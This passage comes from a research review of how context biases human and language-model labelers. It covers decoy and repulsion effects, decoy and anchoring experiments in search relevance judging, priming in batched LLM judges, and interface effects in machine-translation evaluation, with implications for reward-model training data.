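| Orange juice | Number and verbal description | 14% | 26% |
| Orange juice | Verbal description | 26% | 22% |
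| Restaurants | Verbal descriptions of food and atmosphere | 47% | 49% |

Across the series, the effect was significant in four of five tests that used only numbers and in two of five that added pictures or words to the numbers. It was significant in none of the 27 studies where people had to judge at least one attribute without a number.

Frederick and colleagues also failed to replicate several published results. In one famous example, 59 business students chose between magazine subscriptions. Adding a print-only subscription at the same price as the print-and-web subscription raised the print-and-web share from 43% to 72%. Among 256 picnickers in Boston who saw the same materials, that share went from 26% to 23%.

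In the original rectangle experiment, 49 students each made hundreds of judgments. Slightly narrower decoys raised the target's share by only about 2 points, and shorter decoys had no reliable effect. In the repeat, which used fewer judgments per person and a somewhat different layout, the target's share fell from 47% to 42%.

Yang and Lynn (2014) independently reached a similar conclusion in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*. They tried to produce the attraction effect 91 times across 23 product classes and obtained 11 reliable effects, significantly fewer than expected given the statistical power of their studies. Meaningful verbal descriptions and pictures made the effect substantially smaller.

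Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year with five conditions that can hide the effect, which Trendl summarizes. People may already strongly prefer the target or the competitor. Their tastes may differ so much that few are close to undecided. They may fail to see that the decoy is inferior, find it off-putting, or like it enough to choose it. In a separate reply, Simonson also stressed that people have to detect that the target beats the decoy.

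These objections apply to several of the realistic studies. People tend to know whether they prefer apples to oranges, and a moldy orange is disgusting as well as inferior. Jalapeño popcorn isn't plainly worse than butter popcorn to someone who likes jalapeños.

The results for gambles are harder to dismiss. For the smaller prizes, the target offered a 28% chance of $33 and the decoy a 28% chance of $30. Only one person in each format chose the decoy. Without the decoy, choices were also split more evenly with wheels than with numbers, which should have made them easier to shift. Yet with the decoy added, the target gained 16 points with numbers and 1 with wheels.

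Trendl, Neil Stewart and Timothy Mullett designed two experiments to meet the objections. Participants rated films and then chose from sets of three posters. Each set contained two films that the participant liked about equally and a third, worse film that resembled one of them. In the first experiment, the researchers matched films by plot summary, cast and genre, but participants often did not see the intended pairs as similar. In the second, they used finer genre categories and other people's similarity ratings, which produced closer pairs. They found no attraction effect in either experiment, and suggested in a 2021 article that the effect may be limited to stylized experimental materials.

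Rath and colleagues suggest a different reason for such failures. They argue that a proper decoy must lose to the target in a direct choice but roughly tie with the competitor. A film that someone likes less than the target would probably also lose to a competitor they like as much as the target. In the points system above, the target and the competitor would then get one point each. The same can happen with rectangles when the decoy has a smaller area than both of the others.

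To test the idea, Rath and colleagues designed star-like shapes for which the target beat the decoy much more reliably than the competitor did. The stars produced an attraction effect in a triangular layout, where rectangles had produced none overall. A decoy can therefore work with pictures as well as numbers, if people perceive the right pattern of wins and ties among the options.

Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, distinguish visual attributes that people perceive as amounts, such as the volume of a bottle, from those that have no order, such as its color. They argue that this difference explains much of the disagreement between studies that used numbers and studies that used pictures. The visualization research group Aviz, in *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016), ran three experiments that showed options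 as points in a scatterplot, where position stands for an amount. Aviz reported good evidence for the attraction effect in two of them and inconclusive results in the third.

The effect was small in the largest test outside the laboratory. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, studied 3.6 million wine purchases by about 755,000 customers of a British grocery chain. They inferred which wines were on the shelf from purchases in the same store on the same day, and kept sets of 5 to 20 wines. They measured quality by average ratings from a wine app. For pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and one better rated, they checked whether either was superior in both price and quality to the average of the other wines on the shelf.

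When one wine was superior in this sense, customers' preference shifted toward it by roughly 1%. The study shows that a small effect can remain in large sets, even though shoppers may never have seen the quality ratings. It is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment, because stores with different wines may also have different customers. An average of several wines is also not quite a decoy, since it may not match any single bottle.

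### When the worse option does harm

Sometimes the decoy lowers the share of the option it resembles, which researchers call the *repulsion effect*. When Frederick and colleagues added a half-strength grape drink to a choice between normal grape and cherry drinks, the normal grape drink's share fell from 53% to 39%. A bottled spring water's share fell from 70% to 52% when they added another spring water with the brand name Duck Fart.

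Only the bottled water result was clearly significant. The results for television photographs in the table also suggested repulsion, but a repeat with about 4,000 people found no effect in either direction when photographs showed the quality. Results for rectangles are also mixed. Mikhail Spektor and colleagues reported reversed effects in 2018 and 2022 for shapes in a triangular layout, but Rath and colleagues found no effect overall with rectangles in that layout.

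Repulsion may occur because the bad option makes the target, which resembles it, look worse. A weak grape drink may put people off grape drinks in general, much as a scandal lowered trust in politicians as a group in the experiment by Schwarz and Bless. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* proposes another explanation. If the target's strong attribute is extreme, people may judge it "good" and stop comparing options on that attribute, which leaves their attention on the competitor's strength. Neither explanation yet reliably predicts when attraction will give way to repulsion.

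### What to expect with prose answers

The product experiments that described options in words are the most similar to answer labeling. The restaurant with "superb taste" and inattentive waiters gained 2 points from its decoy, far too little to distinguish from chance among 199 people, and the verbally described orange juice lost 4. These descriptions were a line or two long and covered two attributes, whereas a chatbot answer can run to several paragraphs and differ from the other answers in accuracy, clarity, tone and completeness at once. Judging from this evidence, an inferior third answer probably rarely has a large attraction effect on labelers who simply read and choose. An experiment in which crowd workers judged search results with decoys is closer to their task than any of the product experiments.

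Dominance is also hard to see in prose, because a labeler has to check that one answer is at least as good as another in every respect. Many labelers probably form an overall impression of each answer instead. An inferior answer then loses to both of the others, as the less-liked film probably did, without shifting the choice toward either.

Developers sometimes ask labelers to score accuracy or clarity separately before making an overall choice, which could strengthen the effect by putting numbers back in front of them. When people in a version of the television experiment rated picture quality before choosing, the decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41%. When they rated it afterward, the share rose from 34% to 37%, which was not significant. A grid of scores would also encourage people to compare answers one attribute at a time, and Cataldo and Cohen found a stronger attraction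 effect when people compared options that way. But people who wrote down their own numbers for the gambles or the orange juice before choosing showed no attraction effect.

The most natural decoy here is a flawed copy of a good answer. Responses sampled from the same model can be nearly identical except that one contains an arithmetic slip, and a labeler who notices the slip can easily tell which is better. That might raise the good copy's share. But half-strength grape drink and bruised apples were also flawed copies, and people did not choose the originals more often when they were added. A slip in one copy could even make the labeler doubt the reasoning common to both. Without measurements on actual answers, a developer would not know which way to correct the labels.

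Even small shifts would matter if they were consistent. Suppose two answers are equally good, and a decoy regularly appears with the first. A shift from 50% to 59%, about the size of the 1982 average, would give the first answer a score advantage of 0.36. With β at 0.1, that advantage would multiply the policy's odds of producing it by about 38. A shift to 51%, closer to the wine result, would multiply them by about 1.5.

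The similarity effect is a more likely problem for prose. It can occur whenever tastes vary and some answers resemble one another, even without numbers or a visibly dominated answer. Reading each option as a whole strengthened the effect in Cataldo and Cohen's experiment. Labelers who pick the best of several answers can therefore split their votes between similar ones even if there is no attraction effect.

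## Judging search results with decoys on the screen and anchors earlier in the batch

Search engine developers collected human labels on text long before chatbot developers did. In the usual task, a worker reads a short description of what a searcher wants and decides whether a document is relevant to it. Developers use the labels to compare search engines and to train *rankers*, the models that put search results in order. As with chatbot answers, the worker has to judge the text by reading it, without being given a number for its quality.

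In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Eickhoff, 2018), an irrelevant document won almost three times as many first places when the third document was worse but similar to it as when the third document was unrelated. The product experiments that used words suggest a very different result, that a worse third document should make little difference and a similar one should mostly take votes from the document it resembles.

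### Three documents on one screen

Eickhoff used three public collections, one of web pages, one of news articles and one of medical papers. Experts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already judged which documents were relevant to which topics. For each topic in the experiment, Eickhoff selected four documents.

| Document | NIST's judgment | Rule for selecting it |
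|---|---|---|
| A | Relevant | Random draw |
| B | Not relevant | Random draw |
| C | Not relevant | Similar to B, but with a lower relevance score |
| D | Not relevant | Similar to neither A nor B |

Software applied the rules for C and D, using cosine similarity, which gives identical texts a score of 1. C had to score at least 0.7 against B, and D no more than 0.3 against either A or B. The relevance score came from BM25, a standard search formula that favors documents where the query's words occur often, especially the rare ones. If a topic had no documents that met these conditions, Eickhoff drew another topic, until each collection had 50 sets of four.

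Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then ranked three documents from most to least relevant. The screen showed either A, B and C or A, B and D, in random order. A came first most often in both cases, as it should. B came first 35% of the time when shown with C and 12% when shown with D. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because it would be nearly five standard errors even with only one judgment per set in each condition.

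These figures conflict with IIA, which requires the ratio of B's share of first places to A's to stay the same whether C or D is on the screen. With C, B won 35% of first places, so A won at most 65% and the ratio was at least 0.54. With D, B won 12%. A won more first places than D, so it took at least half of the remaining 88%, and the ratio was at most 0.27. Replacing D with C therefore at least roughly doubled the ratio.

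### From wrong choices to worse rankers

Eickhoff next measured how such labels affect the systems that depend on them. He used material from nine yearly editions of TREC, a series of search evaluations that NIST runs. For 500 topic-document pairs from each edition, three workers gave labels through each of several interfaces. The baseline interface showed one document and asked whether it was relevant. The decoy interface asked workers to rank three documents, and Eickhoff counted the top-ranked one as relevant and the other two as not relevant.

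The labels matched NIST's judgments 79% of the time with the baseline interface and 71% with the decoy interface. Agreement fell by 18 percentage points for the 2014 web topics and did not change for the 1994 news topics. The drop was statistically significant in five of the nine editions.

Research groups had entered dozens of search systems in each edition, so Eickhoff also compared the system rankings that different labels produced. A correlation of 1 with the ranking based on NIST's judgments would mean an identical order. The correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the baseline labels and from 0.66 to 0.86 for the decoy labels, which had the lower correlation in all eight editions with data.

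Finally, Eickhoff used the labels to train the rankers LambdaMART, which combines many decision trees, and DRMM, a neural network. The table gives their nDCG scores, measured against NIST's judgments. nDCG runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top. BM25 needs no training, so its score is a useful baseline.

| Collection | Ranker | Trained on decoy labels | Trained on baseline labels | Trained on NIST labels | BM25 |
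|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | LambdaMART | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Web | DRMM | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Medical | LambdaMART | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Medical | DRMM | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| News | LambdaMART | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| News | DRMM | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Rankers trained on decoy labels performed worse than those trained on baseline labels in all six comparisons, and the difference was significant in four. In three cases, the ranker trained on decoy labels also scored below BM25, which needs no training on labels. No ranker trained on baseline labels did.

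A ranker, like a reward model, learns from human labels to score text, so these results show how far a labeling screen can affect a trained system. But they don't isolate the decoy, because the two interfaces also differed in how many documents they showed and what they asked. Ranking forces exactly one document per screen to count as relevant, so a worker who puts B first creates two wrong labels, one for B and one for A. A fair comparison would set rankings of A, B and C against rankings of A, B and D, but Eickhoff reports that comparison only for the share of first places. The drop from 79% to 71% is the effect of the whole three-document interface, and the decoy may be responsible for only part of it.

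### Whether the third document worked as a decoy

The jump from 12% to 35% comes from a fair comparison, but it may not be an attraction effect. No workers chose between A and B alone, so nobody knows whether C raised B's share or D lowered it. Suppose D won 23% of first places, and everyone who chose D would otherwise have chosen B. B would then have won 35% against A alone, the same share it won beside C, and regularity would hold. This seems unlikely, because D would have to be about twice as popular as B although both were irrelevant, but the experiment can't rule it out.

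A and B were also an odd pair for an attraction effect. The products in the 1982 experiment had different strengths, but here workers judged only relevance, and A was relevant while B was not. In the points system that Rath and colleagues describe, A should beat both B and C, and C's presence should not put B ahead. Yet the difference was 23 points, well above the 1982 average of 9 and far larger than anything Frederick and colleagues found with verbal descriptions.

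It is also unclear whether workers saw C as worse than B. BM25 counts matching words and can easily rank two irrelevant documents differently from a human reader. If workers thought C was as good as B, then C was a clone rather than a decoy and should have split B's votes.

B may instead have gained because C seemed to corroborate it. A worker unsure what a brief topic description means could look to the documents for clues. If two of the three cover the same subject, the worker may assume the searcher wanted that subject, and A looks like the odd one out. When D replaces C, all three documents cover different subjects, so B gets no such support. This would explain why the effect was so large, and it does not require C to be worse than B. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying C's relevance while keeping it equally similar to B. B's gain should shrink as C becomes nearly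 as relevant as B if C acts as a decoy, but persist if C acts as corroboration.

A decoy has to be visibly worse than the answer it helps, while corroboration requires only that answers agree. This difference matters for chatbot answers because responses sampled from the same model often agree, even when they are wrong. If a labeler sees three answers to a hard question and two contain the same mistake, the labeler might take the mistake for the consensus. This is an inference from findings about search results, and it would apply most to questions that labelers can't check.

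Eickhoff chose the documents to provoke an effect, so the 35% figure is a poor guide to ordinary labeling, where only some screens would contain such a trio. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022), an account of labeling at Microsoft's search engine Bing, describes these results as extreme cases for that reason.

Ordinary search pages contain similar pairs of better and worse results. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, examined the logs of three user studies, which covered 2,685 queries. They found 2,317 pairs in which one result closely resembled another but was substantially less relevant. The less relevant result was the decoy, and 792 documents had at least one. The researchers compared these documents with very similar ones that had appeared on pages without a decoy.

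People were more likely to click a document, and rated it as more useful, when it had a decoy. In the one dataset of three where the researchers also looked at task difficulty and prior knowledge, documents with decoys got more clicks, longer visits and higher ratings on easier tasks, and higher ratings from people who knew less about the topic. Perhaps a decoy helps a document most when readers can tell that the decoy is worse but have little else to judge the document by, although people may simply respond more favorably to every result when a task is easy.

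The logs aren't enough to establish that the decoys caused the differences, because pages with a decoy may also differ in their other results. The higher usefulness ratings can also be explained without an attraction effect. Range-frequency theory predicts that the better results on a page will be rated higher whenever the page includes a poor result, whether or not the poor result resembles them.

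### Documents judged earlier in the batch

Most search labelers judge documents one after another, so the documents that could affect a label are usually earlier ones. Eickhoff's paper includes a test of anchoring in which the anchor was the worker's own first guess. Workers guessed a document's relevance from its age, its length and a random number called the "k-Index". They then saw the text and could change their answer. Their final labels were right 67% of the time, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once. The test shows that people stick to a first guess about a document, but it doesn't show that one document affects the label of the next.

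Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, had people in a laboratory judge the same documents mixed into different sets. Some sets consisted of the documents most likely to be relevant, and others of random documents or documents of uncertain relevance. People judged 54% of the shared documents relevant when they appeared in the random or uncertain sets, but 42% when they appeared among the likely relevant ones. Smucker and Jethani (2010) had found an effect in the same direction with result lists that contained few or many relevant documents.

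This is contrast, which Falk Scholer and colleagues produced through order alone in an experiment published in 2013. Their 82 participants each began a topic by judging 20 documents of high, medium or low relevance, depending on the group, and then judged 28 more. The researchers called the effect *threshold priming* because they thought the first documents set the threshold for what counts as relevant. Participants who started with highly relevant documents gave the later ones lower labels than those who started with poor documents. Thomas and colleagues put the net difference at about 0.3 points on a four-point scale.

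A four-point scale spans three points from bottom to top, so the shift was a tenth of the scale. The smallest shift in the table of Parducci's comparisons, for facial expressions, was about twice as large. The figures are not fully comparable, because Parducci's are for items near the middle of the range and Scholer's is an average over 28 documents. Still, the effect seems to occur with prose too, but at a smaller size.

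Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz, in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation* (2015), studied how judging one document affects the label given to the next. They sampled 400 queries from Bing and three documents for each, two as anchors and one as the target. One group of professional judges labeled only the targets. Two other groups labeled an anchor before each target, with a different anchor in each group. The 220 judges chose between Bad, Good and Perfect, and each document's label was the majority choice of three judges.

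Good documents tend to appear with other good documents, which could create a false impression of anchoring. To avoid this, Shokouhi and colleagues grouped the targets by their anchor's label and compared each group's labels with those the same targets had received without an anchor. Judges called targets Good more often after a Good anchor and Perfect more often after a Perfect anchor, both examples of assimilation. After a Bad anchor, they called targets Bad less often, which is contrast.

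The evidence is much stronger for Good anchors than for the others. For Bad and Perfect anchors, the test statistics give p-values of about 0.01 and 0.03, which are larger than the published ones. Shokouhi and colleagues checked that the two anchored groups used the labels similarly, but a third group labeled the results without anchors, so some of the difference between anchored and unanchored labels might come from that group's labeling habits.

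The same paper reports a related pattern in six weeks of Bing's logs, covering millions of clicks. Search engineers often treat a visit of 30 seconds or more as a sign that a page was useful. When the first visit lasted 15 seconds or less, 44% of second visits did too, compared with only 18% when the first visit lasted at least 30 seconds. These percentages leave out visits of 16 to 29 seconds. Some people read everything quickly, and some queries return nothing useful, so much of this association probably isn't due to anchoring. But the time people spent on the same page for the same query also differed depending on whether they opened it first or after another page.

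### Why the direction changes

Thomas and colleagues looked for anchoring in Bing's routine labeling, where nobody had arranged the documents. They divided more than 300,000 labels from almost 600 judges into sessions separated by breaks of over an hour. The judges used a five-point scale from "bad" to "perfect". When the first label in a session was "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect" and 13% less likely to be "bad". When the first was "bad", later ones were 9% more likely to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". The pattern held for every label except "fair".

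A generous judge would produce the same pattern without anchoring, because both the first label and the later ones would be high. Thomas and colleagues found that judges at Bing differ a great deal in generosity, with a gap of 13 points on a 100-point scale between the judges at the first and third quartiles. Their better evidence for anchoring is that the first label's influence fades, whereas a judge's generosity would not wear off in ten labels. The second label in a session matched the first more often than the third did, and the third more often than the fourth, until the rate of matching leveled off shortly after the tenth.

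The queries and documents in these sessions came in random order, so the first document usually had nothing to do with the next. When people label chatbot answers, their judgment of an answer about tax law might therefore still affect their judgment of a poem that comes next, although we can't infer the size of that effect from search data.

Long runs of good or bad documents produced contrast, while single documents mostly produced assimilation. Shokouhi and colleagues argue that these results are compatible. Twenty documents can change a judge's idea of what a relevant document looks like. One document is too little to do that, but it may lead the judge to expect the next one to be similar.

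Thomas and colleagues add an explanation based on Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich's account of anchoring, in which people start from an anchor they produced themselves, such as their own previous label, and adjust for the differences they notice. The second label would then stay near the first when two documents are hard to tell apart, but could move far from it when the difference is obvious. This would fit the contrast after Bad documents, since an irrelevant document is easier to tell from a relevant one than a Good document is from a Perfect one.

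In the same session, the last answer might pull a labeler's judgment toward it while the whole batch pushes the labeler's standard the other way, and the two effects would partly cancel. An experiment that found no average effect of earlier answers therefore would not prove that each label was independent of them.

Judges at Bing also gave higher scores to pages from websites they had already seen. The score rose by about 0.5 points out of 100 with each additional page from the same website, so the fifth page got about 2 points more than the first. Versions of the search engine usually differ by no more than a few points. Thomas and colleagues attribute the rise to familiarity, which tends to make people like things more. If labelers recognize chatbots by their style, the one whose answers appear most often in the batch might gain in the same way.

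Other changes during a session depend on time rather than on the other results a judge sees. Scores at Bing rose by about one point per hour and became more uniform while judges worked faster, which suggests fatigue. An upward drift in ratings may therefore have a cause other than the earlier answers.

Even expert judges are sometimes inconsistent. Thomas and colleagues cite a study by Scholer and others in which TREC's judges saw near-identical copies of documents they had already judged for the same topic. The judges gave the copy a different label 15% to 24% of the time, depending on the collection. Other documents seen around the same time may have caused some of these changes, but the judges may also have forgotten the guidelines or come to understand the topic differently.

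### Effects on ratings and on choices

In reward data, the sequence effects would harm pointwise labels most. Suppose a developer collects thumbs up or down on chatbot answers and decides to label only the most promising ones. If labelers reacted as Roegiest and Cormack's participants did, an answer's chance of a thumbs up would fall from 54% to 42% because it appeared among other promising answers. If the developer pooled those labels with earlier ones from random answers, the reward model would learn to score the promising answers too low.

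As with the range-frequency formula, a shared shift in standards should mostly cancel when a labeler chooses between two answers on one screen. The pull of a single previous item would not cancel if the labeler reads the answers one after the other, because the first would be an anchor for the second. Assimilation would make the two seem more alike and push the choice closer to chance, while contrast after a bad first answer would exaggerate the difference. Random order within a batch prevents either effect from always favoring the same answer, but does not remove it from individual labels.

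Eickhoff's result is more troubling for developers who rely on choices. Workers chose among documents on the same screen, and the third document still changed the outcome, which a shift in standards can't explain.

### Language models that judge in batches

Developers who replace human judges with language models often put several items in one prompt to save money. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this produces threshold priming in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, using four now-outdated models. They took ten queries from TREC's 2019 collection, whose human labels run from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (an exact answer). Each prompt began with four or eight documents, either all labeled 0 or all labeled 3, followed by four or eight target documents labeled 2. The model scored every document in the prompt. The same targets appeared after both kinds of opening, in 20 trials per query.

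The table shows how much higher the targets scored after irrelevant documents than after highly relevant ones. The figures are averages calculated from the published scores for the ten queries. A positive number means contrast, as in Scholer's experiment.

| Model | 4 opening documents, 4 targets | 4 opening documents, 8 targets | 8 opening documents, 8 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +0.49 | +0.38 | +0.56 |
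| GPT-4o | +0.59 | +0.50 | +0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | +0.39 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.39 | +0.02 | −0.05 |

For a query about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-4o's average score for the targets in the shortest batches was 1.74 after irrelevant documents and 0.88 after relevant ones. The more capable of the two OpenAI models showed the larger effect in every column, so greater ability did not protect against it. Most of the gaps are larger than the 0.3 points in the human experiment, but the human participants saw less uniform batches. For the models, the targets were the best documents in one prompt and the worst in the other, which is about as strong a contrast as the design allows.

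Llama 2 70B changed direction in the longest batches, where it gave the targets significantly higher scores after relevant documents on five queries and significantly lower scores on two. Overall, this assimilation was barely significant (p = 0.049). Chen and colleagues suggest it may resemble the anchoring that Shokouhi's team found in people. The comparison is loose, because people showed assimilation after one document and the model showed it after eight. GPT-4o also departed from its usual pattern on one query, about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, giving lower scores after irrelevant documents at two of the three batch sizes.

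In a December 2025 follow-up, Chen, Fang and colleagues tested whether a prompt that gives the model a personality, such as very open to experience or not at all neurotic, reduces priming. They used 49 queries from later TREC collections and ran them on GPT-3.5-turbo and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They tested ten personalities in eight set-ups, which varied the number of documents and whether the targets had a human label of 1 or 2. In each set-up, they recorded whether the gap between the two openings was smaller than with no personality prompt.

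On Llama 3 70B, three personalities (high agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high openness) reduced the gap in all eight set-ups. High agreeableness also did so on Llama 3 8B, but it reduced the gap in none of the eight on GPT-3.5-turbo. The best personality on GPT-3.5-turbo, low neuroticism, reduced the gap in six of the eight. A prompt with no real effect would do at least that well about 14% of the time if the set-ups were independent, so one such result among ten personalities is not surprising. Across all ten, GPT-3.5-turbo's gap shrank in only 27 of 80 cases.

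The results are weaker evidence of how common priming is in newer models. Chen and colleagues counted improvements but did not report how large the original gaps were, and they measured each gap as an absolute difference, which does not distinguish contrast from assimilation. They also did not test whether the personality prompts made the scores more accurate. A smaller gap does not guarantee accuracy, because a model that gave every document a 2 would have no gap and still produce labels useless for training a ranker.

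## Rating machine translations alone or side by side

Eickhoff's two search interfaces differed in several ways at once, so his results cannot show how much the extra documents mattered. Machine translation offers more evidence because researchers have repeatedly changed their labeling screen and often measured the effect. Much of this work comes from WMT, a yearly competition that began in 2006 as a workshop. Developers enter systems that all translate the same texts, and people judge the output. Unlike chatbot labelers, these judges have a source text that determines what the output should mean.

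| Main WMT format from | Name | Translations on screen | What the labeler records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Relative ranking | Usually five | An order from best to worst |
| 2017 | Direct assessment | One | A score from 0 to 100 |
| 2024 | Error span annotation (ESA) | One | Major and minor errors, then a score from 0 to 100 |
| 2026 | Contrastive ESA | Several | The same, for every translation on the screen |

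### Five systems on one screen

At first, WMT's judges rated fluency and adequacy on five-point scales. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers switched to ranking in 2007 to get better agreement. *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) describes the 2010 procedure. A judge saw a source sentence, a human translation of it (the reference) and the outputs of five randomly chosen systems, then ranked the outputs, with ties allowed. *Meta-Evaluation of Translation Evaluation Methods* (2016) describes the same procedure for 2013.

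Each ranking yielded ten pairs, and a system's official score was the percentage of its pairs that it won or tied. The organizers also entered the reference translation as if it were another system, to catch judges who clicked at random.

Agreement was modest, averaging 0.49 between judges and 0.65 between a judge's earlier and later answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Bojar and colleagues left out the reference, which is easy to recognize as the best, agreement was reasonably high only for sentences of up to ten words, and the median sentence had 20. In one case, two systems produced the same Czech sentence, and a judge ranked the copies second and fifth. The same judge later ranked them fifth and fourth. These differences were noise, because both copies appeared on the same screen and were compared with the same other translations.

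### How a system gains from weak rivals

Bojar and colleagues also objected that a system's score depended on what it was compared with. A system would lose more comparisons if it was often judged against the reference translation, and win more if it was judged against poor systems.

Suppose system B is slightly better than system A and beats it in 55% of direct comparisons. A beats weak rivals 80% of the time and strong ones 40% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B then beats the same rivals 83% and 45% of the time. Their official scores depend on how often each meets a weak rival:

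| A's comparisons with weak rivals | B's comparisons with weak rivals | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 64% |
| 55% | 45% | 62% | 62% |
| 75% | 25% | 70% | 54% |

In the last row, the worse system leads by 16 points even though no judge has changed their opinion of any translation. The distortion therefore comes from averaging results against unequal opponents, not from a set effect, and a model that estimates all the systems' strengths together can remove it. By 2016, according to slides from WMT (2016), the organizers were using one such skill-rating method, TrueSkill, to convert the ten pairs into scores. But these methods still assume that the three other translations on the screen don't affect how a judge compares A with B. If they do, the estimated strengths will contain that error.

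Random draws kept the problem small in practice. Each system in the 2010 English-Czech contest took part in about 1,500 comparisons. If half of A's potential rivals were weak, chance would typically move the share of weak rivals it faced by about 1.3 percentage points, and its score by about half a point. With 100 comparisons, its score would typically move by about 2 points.

Bojar and colleagues also offer thin evidence. Across all language pairs, they found almost no correlation (−0.11) between a system's score and how often it appeared with the reference. For English to German the correlation was −0.43, but with only 18 systems that could easily be chance. In that language pair, the reference appeared on roughly 19% to 26% of a system's screens, depending on the system, and was one of the system's four comparisons on each of those screens. Moving from the bottom to the top of that range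 would lower a typical system's score by only about one point, even if the system lost to the reference every time.

The results for two Czech systems are similarly unclear. When both appeared on a screen, CU-TECTO ranked higher 37 times and CU-BOJAR 29 times, with 15 ties. Yet CU-BOJAR had the better official score, 65.6% to 60.1%. Bojar and colleagues could not tell whether CU-TECTO had been compared with stronger systems on other screens or whether 81 rankings were too few. Six people then compared the two systems on the 63 sentences from those screens. They preferred CU-BOJAR 125 times and CU-TECTO 118 times, and all six gave the same answer for only 24% of the sentences.

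Ties also made a system's score depend on which other systems were entered. Very similar systems often tie, and the official score counted every tie as a success for both, so these systems raised each other's scores. Bojar and colleagues recommended ignoring ties and dividing wins by wins plus losses.

### One translation at a time

In 2016, WMT tried direct assessment alongside ranking. In *Direct Assessment*, a set of slides for that year's conference, Graham (2016) gave two reasons for considering it as the only method. Its scores correlated highly with the rankings, and it seemed to need half the labeling time or less. Ranking took about eight hours per system, while scoring 500 single translations took about two and a half. Neither reason concerned the influence of one translation on another. In the version that became standard in 2017, raters also needed to know only the target language,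 because they compared each translation with the reference instead of the source.

Under direct assessment, a system's average no longer rose because it happened to be compared with weak systems. But labelers could no longer use the other translations to judge what a 60 or an 80 should mean. In *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs*, Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues (2021) measured the resulting disagreement in the 2019 and 2020 campaigns. They counted two labelers as agreeing if their scores for a document differed by no more than a chosen tolerance, then corrected for chance. With a tolerance of 5 points, agreement was 0.11 in 2019 and 0.12 in 2020. With a tolerance of 15 points, it was 0.28 and 0.33.

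In 2019, WMT showed labelers a document one segment at a time and didn't let them go back. In 2020, to give them more context, it showed them the whole document, still from a single system, and let them revise their scores. The average time for 200 segments rose from 66 to 111 minutes. Agreement on document scores improved, but agreement on the average of the segment scores fell from 0.43 to 0.39 at the 15-point tolerance. The two campaigns used different texts and systems, so the interface may not have caused either change in agreement.

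Song and colleagues report that direct assessment needs at least 15 judgments per item to be reliable, and that as systems improved, it wrongly ranked good human translations below machine output. In 2021 WMT introduced Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which experts mark each error's category and severity, and a formula converts the marks into a score. In ESA, introduced in 2024, labelers mark each error's severity but not its category, then choose the score themselves.

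Both methods usually showed one translation at a time. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) points out that this causes a calibration problem in common labeling tools, because a labeler who discovers a new kind of error halfway through a batch can't return to earlier screens to mark it.

### Marking errors in two translations at once

Song and colleagues tested whether seeing a second translation helps raters. They took news texts from the 2023 competition, 377 Chinese segments translated into English and 104 English segments translated into German, and chose five pairs of similarly good systems for each language pair. Professional translators marked errors in one translation, marked errors in two side by side, or said which of two was better and by how much. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats.

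| Measure | Errors, one translation | Errors, two translations | Preference only, two translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the better translation, Chinese-English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement on the better translation, English-German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shared errors marked in both, Chinese-English | 27% | 68% | n/a |
| Shared errors marked in both, English-German | 45% | 79% | n/a |
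| Ties, Chinese-English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English-German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

The agreement figures are again corrected for chance. The largest gain from marking errors side by side was in consistency. When two translations contained the same error, translators working on one at a time often marked it in only one of them, which created a false difference in quality. This probably explains why ties were so rare when translations were rated alone. Choosing the better translation without marking errors cost about a third less than MQM but produced less agreement than marking errors side by side.

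Consistency also improved between translations that never shared a screen, from 27% to 47% for Chinese-English and from 46% to 64% for English-German. Song and colleagues suggest that side-by-side work sharpens a translator's standards in general. Experience could also explain the improvement, because the translators labeled the single translations in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024, with other projects in between. It may also account for some of the gain for translations on the same screen.

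None of these measures tests for a set effect, because translators could be perfectly consistent while marking a harmless phrase as an error in both translations. The closest thing to a test is that one English-German system, GPT-4, was shown beside two different systems. Its scores were nearly the same, −0.29 and −0.31 on a standardized scale where lower is better. Song and colleagues conclude that side-by-side marking doesn't compromise the evaluation of individual systems. But the other two systems were almost equally good, with scores of −0.35 and −0.32, so any contrast effect would probably have been small. A stronger test would have placed GPT-4 beside one excellent translation and one poor one.

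Some set effects may make labels more accurate. Suppose a translation leaves out a clause, and a labeler notices only because the translation beside it includes the clause. The labeler then gives the first translation a lower, more accurate score. The Chinese-English data provide some evidence for this. Song and colleagues reviewed 50 segments from one system and found many accuracy errors that were marked when translations appeared side by side but not when the same translations appeared alone.

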